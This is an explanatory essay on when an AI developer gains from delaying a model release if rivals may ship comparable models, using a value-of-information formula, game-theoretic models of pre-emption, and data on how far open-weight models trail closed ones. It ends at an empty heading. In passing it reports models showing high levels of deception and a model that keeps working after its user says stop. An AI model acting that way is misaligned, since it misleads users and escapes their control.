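# Delaying an AI release when competitors may release comparable models

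## What delaying a release is meant to achieve

Delaying an AI release means withholding a finished model from users for a time so that the developer can test it further, repair it, or guard it better against misuse. Developers consider this when they suspect that a model has a dangerous flaw. For example, it might continue a task after its user tells it to stop, or help a novice break into computer systems. During the delay, users go without the model, the company earns nothing from it, and competitors catch up. If a competitor soon releases a comparable model with the same flaw, people may suffer much of the harm anyway, and the delay will have protected hardly anyone.

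In September 2026, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

In the simplest case, the company can release the model today, even though it may have a flaw, or spend weeks or months looking for flaws and fixing what it finds. Rivals complicate this choice considerably, and their effect is easier to see after comparing the two options without them.

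### Delays, pauses and partial releases

Delaying a release keeps a finished model from the public, whereas pausing development stops work on the next one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paused development in November 2026 when it put off training its next model by at least six weeks, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI was doing both at once when it held back Astra, because it had paused the training of its most advanced models the week before.

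A release delay is meant to fix a flaw in one product, while a pause in development gives safety researchers time to learn things that will help with every later model. The value of a pause depends heavily on its timing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates this for a scenario of AI takeoff, a period of very fast progress. A month's pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, by 0.117. The benefit shrinks the later the pause starts, and from about month 16 a pause does more harm than good. By then the current model is dangerous, so pausing prolongs people's exposure to it, and few risky steps remain for the new knowledge to make safer. A release delay does not expose the public in this way, because the model stays unreleased while the company works on it. But staff may keep using the model and thieves may try to copy it, so the delay does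 little to reduce any danger it poses inside the company.

Delay overlaps with other ways of limiting access. To outsiders, a delay with no end date looks much like a decision to withhold the model permanently. For example, Beaumont described OpenAI as delaying Astra, while Ray described it as shelving the model. A company can also delay general release but give early access to a few selected users, typically people who defend computer systems. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release decisions, models this as a pre-release that gives the defender the newest model and leaves the attacker one generation behind.

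In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) calls such a period a defender-first window and compares it with three alternatives: controlled access, in which the company decides who may use the model and can cut them off; open weights with safeguards; and open weights with almost none. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, and a skilled user can strip out the safeguards. The company cannot recall an open-weight model, so a flaw it finds late is much harder to fix.

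A developer can also add safeguards instead of delaying a release. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model was capable enough to require the company's stricter protections, called ASL-3. It applied them anyway, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues recount in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025). Users didn't have to wait for tests to settle the question, though the protections might prove unnecessary.

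### When a test is worth waiting for

A delay helps only if the company learns something during it and acts on what it learns. Decision theorists call the worth of such learning the value of information, which is the most a decision-maker should be willing to pay to know something before deciding. Someone planning to buy a used car, for example, benefits from paying a mechanic to inspect it only if a bad report would make her walk away or bargain down the price.

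Zhang and Esposito (2026) prove the same point in *Reliability of AI Agents* for a firm that runs an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. If the firm cannot repair the agent, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, evaluation does not change its expected losses from failures, however many sessions it checks. The firm therefore loses whatever it spends on evaluation. The same is true of a firm that could repair everything for free, since it would do so regardless of the findings.

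A company that delays a model to test it must be able to move the launch date. Suppose it announces six weeks of testing, but has promised customers the model in week seven and has no engineers free for repairs. Even with excellent tests, the delay would achieve nothing, because the company could neither fix the problems it found nor postpone the launch. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) therefore recommends specifying which decisions hinge on an evaluation before building it. Anthropic's pause at least had a movable end date. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

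### The calculation without a rival

Four numbers are enough for a first estimate. Let p be the chance that the model has a dangerous flaw, L the loss if the company releases it with the flaw, and d the chance that the delay finds the flaw and fixes it. Let C be the cost of delay, meaning everything given up by waiting: the users' benefits, the revenue, and the company's position against its rivals. Then

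value of waiting = p × d × L − C

Take p = 0.1, d = 0.8, L = 1000 and C = 30, in arbitrary units. The delay averts an expected harm of 0.1 × 0.8 × 1000 = 80 and costs 30, so waiting is worth 50. Listing the possible cases gives the same answer:

| Case | Chance | Loss if the company releases now | Loss if it waits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A flaw that the delay would fix | 0.08 | 1000 | 0 |
| A flaw that the delay would miss | 0.02 | 1000 | 1000 |
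| No flaw | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected harm | | 100 | 20 |
| Cost of delay | | 0 | 30 |
| Total | | 100 | 50 |

Even after the delay, an expected harm of 20 remains. In 92 cases out of 100, the company loses 30 units without any benefit, because the model had no flaw or the tests missed it. A worthwhile delay will therefore usually look pointless afterwards, which makes it harder to defend to shareholders.

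The result leaves some room for error. If only one estimate changes, waiting is still worthwhile as long as the chance of a flaw stays above 3.75%, the chance that the delay fixes it stays above 30%, or the cost of delay stays below 80. The loss L is probably the hardest of the four to estimate, and it would have to fall from 1000 to 375 before waiting was no longer worthwhile.

A company that is nearly sure its model is sound should not wait, and one that is nearly sure its model is dangerous beyond repair can shelve it without more tests. Testing is worthwhile somewhere between these extremes. McCardle's model of firms considering a new technology, as described in *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy*, follows the same pattern. A firm adopts the technology if the expected benefit is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the benefit is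 below a lower one, and pays for more information only if the benefit falls between them. The thresholds move closer together as the firm learns more, so it eventually stops gathering information.

The formula simplifies a good deal, for example by fixing the length of the delay. In practice, a longer delay tends to raise both d and C, and the best test may take too long. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for toxicity tests on chemicals. It starts with what a test would be worth if its result came at once, then subtracts a cost of delay and the price of the test. The paper compares a one-year test costing $5,000 with a five-year test costing $5 million that narrows the uncertainty much further. The regulator in its model restricts a chemical only when fairly sure that the risk exceeds a set target. For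 a hypothetical chemical with potentially fatal effects and very little prior evidence, the five-year test would have been worth more if results were instant, at $36.7 billion against $31.4 billion. After subtracting the cost of delay, the one-year test was worth more, at $28.9 billion against $23.1 billion. The five-year test stayed ahead in two other scenarios with different starting uncertainties.

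People go on breathing or swallowing an untested chemical while the test runs, so the delay can make them ill. By contrast, the harm from delaying an AI model's release is mostly that its benefits arrive late, and it depends on how much users would have gained in the meantime.

The formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose the tests also wrongly flag one sound model in ten. Sound models are so much more common than flawed ones in the example that false alarms (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09) would slightly outnumber the flaws that the company finds and fixes (0.08). If each false alarm caused a delay that lost another 30 units, the value of waiting would fall only from 50 to 47.3. But if a false alarm led the company to abandon a good model worth 600 units, the expected loss would be 54, which is more than the value of waiting. An older study, which Hagiwara and colleagues cite, applied similar accounting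 to lifetime experiments on rodents. It sorted chemicals by whether they cause cancer in people and whether the animal test was positive, and found that the test was not cost-effective for most chemicals.

Some flaws appear only in use. Zhang and Esposito followed an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using reviewers' scores for 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026. Its reliability changed materially even between the firm's logged updates. They roughly estimated that after about five weeks, the uncertainty in a forecast based on an old evaluation was as large as the biggest change they saw from any update. Suppliers can alter a model without changing its name, and the mix of users can change too. A company cannot observe real users while it tests privately, which limits how large d can be, and a longer delay postpones learning from them. This is a reason to release sooner, at least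 where early failures are likely to be small and the company can still correct or withdraw the model.

L depends heavily on whether the developer can withdraw the release, and a single number doesn't show this. Commey's model separates a release's ongoing benefits, its ongoing harms, and a one-time loss for consequences that nobody can undo. In the baseline version, the one-time loss is zero for controlled access and positive for open weights, because nobody can recall copied parameters.

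### Absolute risk, marginal risk and counterfactual impact

People often disagree about rivals because they are measuring different things. Absolute risk is the whole risk that something poses, regardless of what else is around, such as the chance that a driver crashes on the way home for any reason. Marginal risk is the risk that something adds to a stated baseline, such as how much two glasses of wine raise the driver's chance of crashing. It depends on the baseline, since the wine may add more risk on an icy road than on a dry one. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if someone does a thing and what would have happened otherwise. A barman who refuses the driver a third glass has no counterfactual impact if the driver gets it at the bar next door.

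Williams and colleagues note that absolute risk from AI is hard to measure because catastrophes are rare and depend on context. Developers therefore often assess marginal risk, which they measure against a baseline. The baseline can be how well people do the same task, the models of a past year, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes between a world without modern AI systems and a world that already contains the most risk-enabling models available. Its review of developers' safety policies found that they don't consistently specify which of these two baselines they use.

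Other fields also compare new risks with what already exists. A principle in European transport regulation requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the state of the art, and in biosecurity one more laboratory working on a virus may add little risk if several already do. Using a competitor's poor record as the baseline is stranger. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

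In the numerical example, releasing the model now carries an absolute risk of 100 units, and waiting lowers it to 20. The delay's counterfactual impact on harm is the full difference of 80 only if nobody else exposes the public to the same flaw in the meantime. When a competitor is about to release a comparable model without the fix, the company has to ask how much of those 80 units of harm would occur even if it waited.

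## Adding a rival's release to the calculation

The answer depends on how likely the rival is to release its model and how much harm that model would do on top of the company's own. Suppose there is one rival, and either both models have the flaw or neither does. If only one model is released with the flaw, the loss is L. If both are, the loss is L × (2 − s), where s is the replacement share. This loss ranges from L when s is 1, because the second model adds no harm, to 2L when s is 0, because it adds as much harm as the first.

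A flaw that lets novices break into computer systems might have a replacement share near 1, because an attacker needs only one model with the flaw. The share would be near 0 for a flaw that makes a model delete its users' files, if the two companies had different customers.

Let q, the rival release probability, be the chance that the rival releases a comparable model without the fix within the period that matters. Assume at first that the company's own decision does not affect q.

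### Deriving the formula

Take the case in which the model has the flaw. If the company releases it now, the model does harm L. With probability q the rival's model arrives as well and adds L × (1 − s). The expected loss is therefore

L × [1 + q × (1 − s)]

If the company waits, it finds and fixes the flaw with probability d. Only the rival's model can then do harm, so the expected loss is q × L. With probability 1 − d the company misses the flaw and releases the model with it after all, and the expected loss is the same as if it had released at once. Waiting thus makes a difference only when it leads to a fix, and in that case it lowers the expected loss by

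L × [1 + q × (1 − s)] − q × L = L × (1 − s × q)

The chance that the model has a flaw and the delay fixes it is p × d. Multiplying by this and subtracting the cost of delay gives

value of waiting = p × d × L × (1 − s × q) − C

The only new part is (1 − s × q), the fraction of the harm that the delay still averts once there is a rival. Commey's model has a close parallel. When calculating how much capability a release adds for a given group of users, Commey counts only the chance that they would not have found an adequate substitute by then. A competitor's release is one way they might find a substitute.

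In the numerical example, p × d × L was 80 and C was 30. Suppose that s and q are both 0.9, so the rival will probably release and its model would replace most of the harm. The delay then averts only 80 × 0.19 = 15.2 units of expected harm, and the value of waiting falls from 50 to about −15. The same result case by case:

| Case | Chance | Expected loss if the company releases now | Expected loss if it waits |
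| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A flaw that the delay would fix | 0.08 | 1090 | 900 |
| A flaw that the delay would miss | 0.02 | 1090 | 1090 |
| No flaw | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected harm | | 109 | 93.8 |
| Cost of delay | | 0 | 30 |
| Total | | 109 | 123.8 |

Without the rival, the expected harm was 100 if the company released and 20 if it waited. Including the rival more than quadruples the expected harm from waiting but barely changes the expected harm from releasing.

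### Why a near-certain rival release is not enough

Waiting breaks even when the harm it averts equals its cost, which happens when

s × q = 1 − C / (p × d × L)

In the example, this is 1 − 30/80 = 0.625. Waiting is better than releasing now if the product of s and q is below 0.625, and worse if it is above.

The value of waiting depends on the product of q and s, so a high q alone doesn't settle whether to wait. If the rival is certain to release, waiting is still worthwhile as long as s is below 0.625. With s = 0.5, for example, waiting is worth 80 × 0.5 − 30 = 10. If the harms add up (s = 0), waiting is worth 50, the same as without a rival, because the company can still prevent the harm from its own model. A company that argues "someone else will release it anyway" has estimated q and tacitly assumed that s is close to 1.

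The size of the possible loss also matters. If L were ten times as large, the break-even point would rise to 0.9625, and with s and q both at 0.9, waiting would be worth 122 instead of −15. Even a small chance of making a difference can justify a delay when the possible loss is very large compared with the cost. But if s × q is exactly 1, L drops out of the formula and waiting loses C, however bad the flaw is.

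### If the rival reacts

The rival may also respond to what the company does. It might rush out its own model after seeing a competitor launch, or it might take advantage of a competitor's delay to get ahead. The rival release probability then has two values, q-wait if the company waits and q-release if it releases now. Going through the same steps with these two values gives the general form:

value of waiting = p × L × [d × (1 − s × q-wait) + (1 − s) × (q-release − q-wait)] − C

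The two terms are easiest to understand if the rival's behaviour changes first and the company's decision second. At the start, the company releases now, and the rival's model joins the company's with probability q-release. If the company still releases but the rival behaves as if the company had waited, that probability becomes q-wait. Each such arrival would add (1 − s) × L to the harm, so the second term is this amount multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. If the company then waits and the rival's behaviour stays the same, the gain is the one already derived, with q-wait in place of q, which is the first term.

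The second term is positive if releasing makes the rival more likely to release, and negative if waiting does. It is zero if s is 1, because the company's own flawed model would already do all the harm. Even then, q-wait affects the first term, since a fix achieves little if the rival releases a model with the same flaw anyway. If the rival doesn't react to the company's decision, the two probabilities are equal and the formula reduces to the simpler one.

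### Learning from a rival's release

In the calculation so far, the rival has either made waiting less valuable or left its value unchanged. But the rival's release can also make waiting more valuable by revealing how such models fail. Once the rival's model is public, the company can see which flaws ordinary users run into and check its own model for the same flaws, which private tests might have missed.

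Suppose s is 0.7 and q is 0.9. With d = 0.8, the delay averts 80 × 0.37 = 29.6 units and waiting is worth −0.4, so releasing now is slightly better. If watching the rival raises d to 0.9, the delay averts 33.3 units and waiting is worth 3.3. An increase in d to just over 0.81 would have been enough to make waiting the better choice.

This calculation slightly overstates the value of waiting, because it raises d even when the rival never releases and the company has nothing to learn from. If d is 0.9 when the rival releases and stays at 0.8 when it doesn't, the value of waiting is 2.3. Learning from a rival helps less than it first seems to, because the company learns most when the rival's model is already doing much of the harm.

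If the rival's model has been in wide use for a month without trouble, the company can lower its estimate of p and perhaps end the delay early. That evidence covers only flaws that the two models are likely to share and that would show up within the month.

Economists have long studied this advantage of going second. In *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey of theory and evidence, Hoppe (2002) cites an analysis of 50 markets in which almost half of the pioneers did not survive and late entrants were more successful on average. Earlier studies had made pioneers look more successful by leaving out many that failed. These findings concern commercial success and don't show that followers' products are safer.

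### How competition erodes the gain from waiting

A rival also affects C, because a company that waits may lose its place in the market. The economics of real options deals with this problem. A real option is the opportunity to invest now or later, by analogy with a financial option to buy a share at a set price. In *Real Options and Game Theory*, Weeds (2002) gives three conditions under which such an option has value: the future is uncertain, the firm cannot fully undo the decision, and it can wait. A company with a possibly flawed model meets the first two, since it doesn't know whether the flaw exists and cannot undo all the consequences of a release.

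Competition threatens the third condition. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how businesses adopt AI, subtracts a fixed cost for competition, similar to C here, from the value of waiting. Weeds considers this inadequate because rivals can determine whether a firm can wait at all.

The mechanism is pre-emption, or acting early to get ahead of a rival. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analysed it for two firms that can each adopt a new technology. Hoppe explains the reasoning using a technology that becomes cheaper to adopt over time. If the most profitable time to be first is month 12 and one firm plans to adopt then, the other does better by adopting in month 11. The first firm would then rather adopt in month 10, and so on. The process stops only when adopting first is so early that it is no more profitable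 than adopting second.

Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, adds uncertainty about the value of the prize. Two firms can each pay for a research project aimed at the same patent, whose value rises and falls unpredictably. Once a firm invests, its breakthrough comes at a random time, and the first firm to succeed wins the whole prize. In the extreme case where research succeeds almost immediately, the fear of pre-emption removes the option to wait. With an interest rate of 5% and a patent whose value has no trend and an annual volatility of 20%, Weeds's formulas imply that a lone firm would wait until the patent was worth about 1.86 times the cost of the research. With a rival, the first firm invests as soon as the patent is worth as much as the research costs, so it expects to gain nothing.

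Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. Hoppe describes a study of American newspapers' adoption of offset printing presses between 1964 and 1967. Where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press, as one would expect if competition speeds up adoption. But a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found little sign that a firm's place in the order of adoption mattered.

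### When rivals wait anyway

Competing firms don't always try to pre-empt each other. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, both firms can adopt late if the gain from pre-empting is small enough. Weeds finds that two firms may even wait longer than a lone firm would. Once one invests, the other soon follows, and from then on both have an equal chance of winning the patent, so investing first gives only a brief head start. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until near the finish because anyone who sprints early will make the others speed up too. Such delay is more likely when the patent's value is more volatile, research takes longer to succeed, and interest rates are higher.

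Uncertainty about the product itself can have a similar effect. In a model that Hoppe describes, the first firm to adopt a technology reveals to everyone whether the technology works. The firms race to be first if it will probably work, but each prefers to let the other try it if the chance of success is below a certain level. A small drop in that chance can turn a race into a waiting game and leave both firms better off, because they stop wasting their gains on adopting too early. Hoppe also argues that a firm gives up less by waiting if it must share its market, because it earns less from entering.

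Whether an AI company should wait depends heavily on how long a head start lasts. Weeds expects firms to pre-empt rivals when being first gives a lasting advantage, and to wait when a rival would quickly follow and erase it. If competitors match each new model within weeks, q is high, which weakens the case for waiting, although C should also be lower because the company gains little by being first. With s and q at 0.9, waiting would break even if C fell from 30 to about 15.

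In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that the size of a possible catastrophe makes no difference to whether a company holds back if the catastrophe would harm everyone equally. In Tan's model, two players can deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize, but if the system turns out to be unsafe, both players suffer the same loss. Because that loss is the same whether a player goes first or second, it cancels out when the player compares the two options.

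Suppose deployment costs 10 and is safe with a probability of 0.8, and the second player gets nothing. Going first is better than going second once the prize exceeds 12.5, whatever the size of the catastrophe. But deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds 37.5 if the catastrophe causes a loss of 100, or 262.5 if the loss is 1000. Between the two thresholds, players deploy even though they expect to lose. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

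This corresponds to the case where s × q is 1. The result depends on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other deploys at the same point and with the same chance of disaster. Tan notes that in a nuclear standoff, a player who holds back can avoid the disaster, so a greater potential loss does discourage a first strike.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a different conclusion by modeling two firms that can watch each other and slow down, pause or resume at any time. A disaster ends both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely as the leading firm's technology gets further ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do, and when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm is willing to pause in this model because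 its rival also wants to avoid the disaster. But if a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a lead before the other responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

Rivals do not always show the extra patience that Weeds found. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that a firm that stops developing a technology cannot start again, and that the risk of disaster comes from developing it. In this model, two competitors always develop the technology at least as far as a lone firm would.

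### One rival, one flaw, one date

The formula assumes a single rival. With several, q has to be the chance that at least one of them releases an unfixed model. If three rivals each have an independent 50% chance, q is 0.875. With s = 0.9, waiting is then worth −13, compared with 14 if there is only one such rival. This assumes that the company's model adds as much harm to three rivals' models as it does to one. The behaviour of several rivals is also harder to predict. Fudenberg and Tirole found that pre-emption equalises profits when there are two firms, but not always when there are more. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (2014) showed that investments can bunch together when there are more than two players.

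The assumption that the rival's model shares the flaw matters even more. If there is only an even chance that it does, with s and q still at 0.9, the chance that the rival exposes the public to the same flaw is 0.45, and the value of waiting rises from about −15 to 17.6. As long as the rival doesn't react to the company's decision and the harms don't interact, any other flaws in the rival's model do the same damage whether or not the company waits, so they don't affect the calculation.

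The company's own model may have several flaws, each with its own p, L, d and s. If the harms are separate, the company can estimate the harm averted for each flaw and add the results. It counts C only once, so a delay may be worthwhile even if no single flaw would justify it.

Finally, the formula does not include time. *The Oracle's Gambit* lets a laboratory choose how long to delay a public release, but its model has no rival laboratory. With a rival, q depends on the length of the period that matters. For illustration, suppose the rival's release is equally likely at any moment until it happens, at the rate of 0.95 a year that Commey assumes for sophisticated attackers finding a substitute. Then q is 0.21 over three months, 0.61 over one year and 0.85 over two. With s = 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, waiting is worth about 35, 6 and −11 respectively.

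Even when q is correct, it doesn't account for when the rival releases. Suppose that a flawed model would do its harm evenly over a year, that a second such model would add no harm, and that the rival is certain to release after eight months. With s and q both at 1, the formula gives −30. But a company that fixes its model before release still spares the public eight months of harm, two thirds of the total, so waiting is worth about 23.

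## How soon rivals match a leading model

Commey's assumed rate of 0.95 a year implies that sophisticated attackers take a little over a year, on average, to find a substitute. Measurements from 2026 suggest that rivals usually arrive sooner. Most of these measurements compare open-weight models with closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. Open-weight rivals matter a great deal for q because users can remove their safeguards. Closed rivals tend to arrive even sooner, but their protections are more likely to last.

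### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

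AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and looked for earlier closed models with similar success rates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, on this test. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks.

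In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. The model matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new networks with stronger defences.

The research group Epoch AI combines several tests into an index of hacking ability. In October 2026, Barry used it to compare Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 with closed models and found a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The lag in general ability is shorter, averaging four months between January and May 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

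In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind closed models in December, using a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date.

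### Why the figures differ

Some of the difference depends on the date when the gap is measured. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro went from two months behind to three although the model had not changed.

The measured lag depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, recorded when a closed model first passed each score threshold and how much later an open one did. The lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten on those with private questions. The lag may be shorter on public questions because developers of open models trained on them or tuned their models to do well on them. The lag on private questions may also be overstated, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly.

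The lag also depends on what the test measures. Besides the longer lag in hacking, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed in hacking since 2025, but the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that it had widened since January 2025. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that the gap in general capability roughly halved between early 2024 and spring 2026, from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. The best models improved by about 1.03 standard deviations a year, so the gap fell from about nine months to four and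 a half.

Each of these lags could be measured only once a rival had caught up, so a leap that is unusually hard to match would not show up in the figures until someone had matched it. For example, the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview in January 2025, closing a gap that had lasted 4.3 months. AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that two closed models had made in April. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched a closed model released after those jumps, so the followers kept up in this case.

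An average wait of five months is a reasonable working figure for open-weight rivals, with three and nine months as plausible alternatives.

### How closely the leading developers follow one another

The leading closed models often perform almost equally well. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

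Zhang and colleagues studied how often developers release comparable rival models, using sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. They followed the best-selling models of four developers and found that each model faced between 48 and 74 comparable or better rival releases over its life, more than one every two weeks. Their definition of "comparable" is generous and includes models that were about three months behind at the average pace of progress. Developers released eleven models a year in the top tenth for capability.

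Anthropic had the largest revenue on the marketplace in 106 of 116 weeks. It released 8 of the 30 frontier models in that part of the data, and the median one came a week after a rival's frontier release. If the rivals' 22 releases had been scattered at random over the same weeks, the median wait would have been between three and four weeks. This suggests that Anthropic tends to release soon after its rivals, though eight releases are too few to be sure. Zhang and colleagues interpret the pattern as partly a response to rivals.

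A frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, mostly to newer models from other companies. At the rate Zhang and colleagues estimate, a model that launched six weeks late would have roughly a third less market share than if it had launched on time. The loss is probably smaller among large businesses, which take longer to switch.

Zhang and colleagues also treat releases as a game between two equal developers. Each month, a developer can pay a fixed cost to release a model at the frontier of research, or keep selling its current one. When a release costs 0.6% of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases four times a year, typically two months after its rival, and the lead changes eight times a year. Each tries to pull ahead rather than keep pace, because pulling ahead raises profit disproportionately. When a release costs between 1% and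 3% of annual revenue, the game has no stable pattern of this kind.

The paper compares this with what a planner would choose to maximize the combined gain for developers and their customers. At the 0.6% cost, the planner would have each developer release twelve times a year, or six if customers are more sensitive to price. A cartel that cared only about joint profit would choose three. By the planner's standard, competing developers release too rarely.

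However, this economic model leaves out the harm that a flawed AI model might do. It includes testing and safety work only as part of the cost of a release. If each release also carried an expected harm, the planner would want fewer releases, possibly fewer than competition produces.

### From a lag to a probability

To use a lag in the formula for waiting, a company has to convert it into the chance that a rival arrives within the period that matters. The simplest method is to assume a constant arrival rate, as in the earlier calculation with Commey's figure. If the average wait is m months and the period that matters is t months, the chance of an arrival is

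1 − e^(−t/m)

where e is about 2.718. With an average wait of five months, the chance is 24% within six weeks, 45% within three months and 91% within a year.

If every arrival lacks the fix, this chance is q. The table gives q for three average waits, along with the value of waiting in the numerical example when s = 0.9 and the other numbers are unchanged.

| Average wait for a rival | Six weeks | Three months | One year |
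| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three months | q = 0.37, worth 23 | q = 0.63, worth 4 | q = 0.98, worth −21 |
| Five months | q = 0.24, worth 33 | q = 0.45, worth 18 | q = 0.91, worth −15 |
| Nine months | q = 0.14, worth 40 | q = 0.28, worth 30 | q = 0.74, worth −3 |

Which column applies depends on how long the flaw would keep doing harm, which may be much longer than the delay. If attackers could exploit the flaw for a year, the one-year column applies even to a six-week delay. The six-week column would suit a flaw that becomes harmless once software companies patch the weaknesses it exposes.

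In this example, the result depends more on the choice of period than on the disagreement about lags. Waiting is worthwhile for all three average waits if the period is three months, but for none of them if it is a year.

Assuming a constant rate probably overstates the chance of a very early arrival, at least for open-weight models. Raschka gives the lag at release for five prominent models, which ranges from 64 to 175 days and averages 107. At a constant rate with that average, about 45% of arrivals would come within the first 64 days, but none of the five came sooner than that. Five hand-picked releases are not conclusive, but a follower presumably needs some minimum time to catch up.

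A company deciding whether to delay also doesn't know how far along its rivals are. They may have been training a comparable model for months, and if so, they are more likely to release it soon than the company would estimate from the measured lags.

### A similar score and the same dangerous ability

A rival can match a model's overall score without matching the ability that makes it dangerous. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security vulnerabilities, beating Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks. A company worried about models building attacks therefore still had some lead to protect, but it had none in finding vulnerabilities.

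The best open-weight model can still be less capable than the leading closed models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

A rival model can trail the leaders and still be capable enough to cause the harm that a delay is meant to prevent. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. By then, holding back a stronger model to prevent this attack would have achieved little, even though GLM-5.3 was still months behind on the hacking index.

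In Commey's model, the wait ends when an attacker first has an adequate substitute for a particular capability. The average wait therefore has to refer to a particular harmful task, since an AI model that can find vulnerabilities may still be unable to break into a network on its own.

### Copying a released model

Most of the measured lags follow a public release, which itself helps rivals catch up. For example, rivals can train their own models on the released model's outputs, a technique called distillation. They cannot do this with a model they have no access to, so they may take longer to match a withheld model than the measured lags suggest.

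Commey lists several routes to a substitute, including distillation, theft, leaks, independent development and access through intermediaries. If the routes are independent and each has a constant rate, the rates add. An average wait of five months means a total rate of 0.2 a month. As an illustration, if half of this rate came from copying that a public release makes possible, withholding the model would reduce the rate to 0.1 a month and lengthen the average wait to ten months.

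Rivals can copy a model once it is released, so the probability that they release a comparable one depends on the company's decision. Over a year, that probability is 0.91 if the company releases its model (q-release) and 0.70 if it withholds the model for the whole year (q-wait). By the general formula, waiting the whole year would be worth about 2 instead of −15. That assumes C stays at 30, which is unlikely for such a long delay. If the company waits only six weeks, rivals can start copying the model's abilities as soon as it comes out, though not necessarily its safeguards. q-wait is then 0.90, and the value of waiting rises by only about 1.

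How much copying helps rivals catch up is uncertain, and one case suggests that it may not be decisive. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, yet within five months Z.ai had GLM-5.3, which can also build complete cyberattacks on its own. That lag is within the usual range after a public release. But Z.ai could learn from other companies' public models, and the two models may not be equally capable.

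### Rivals with safeguards of their own

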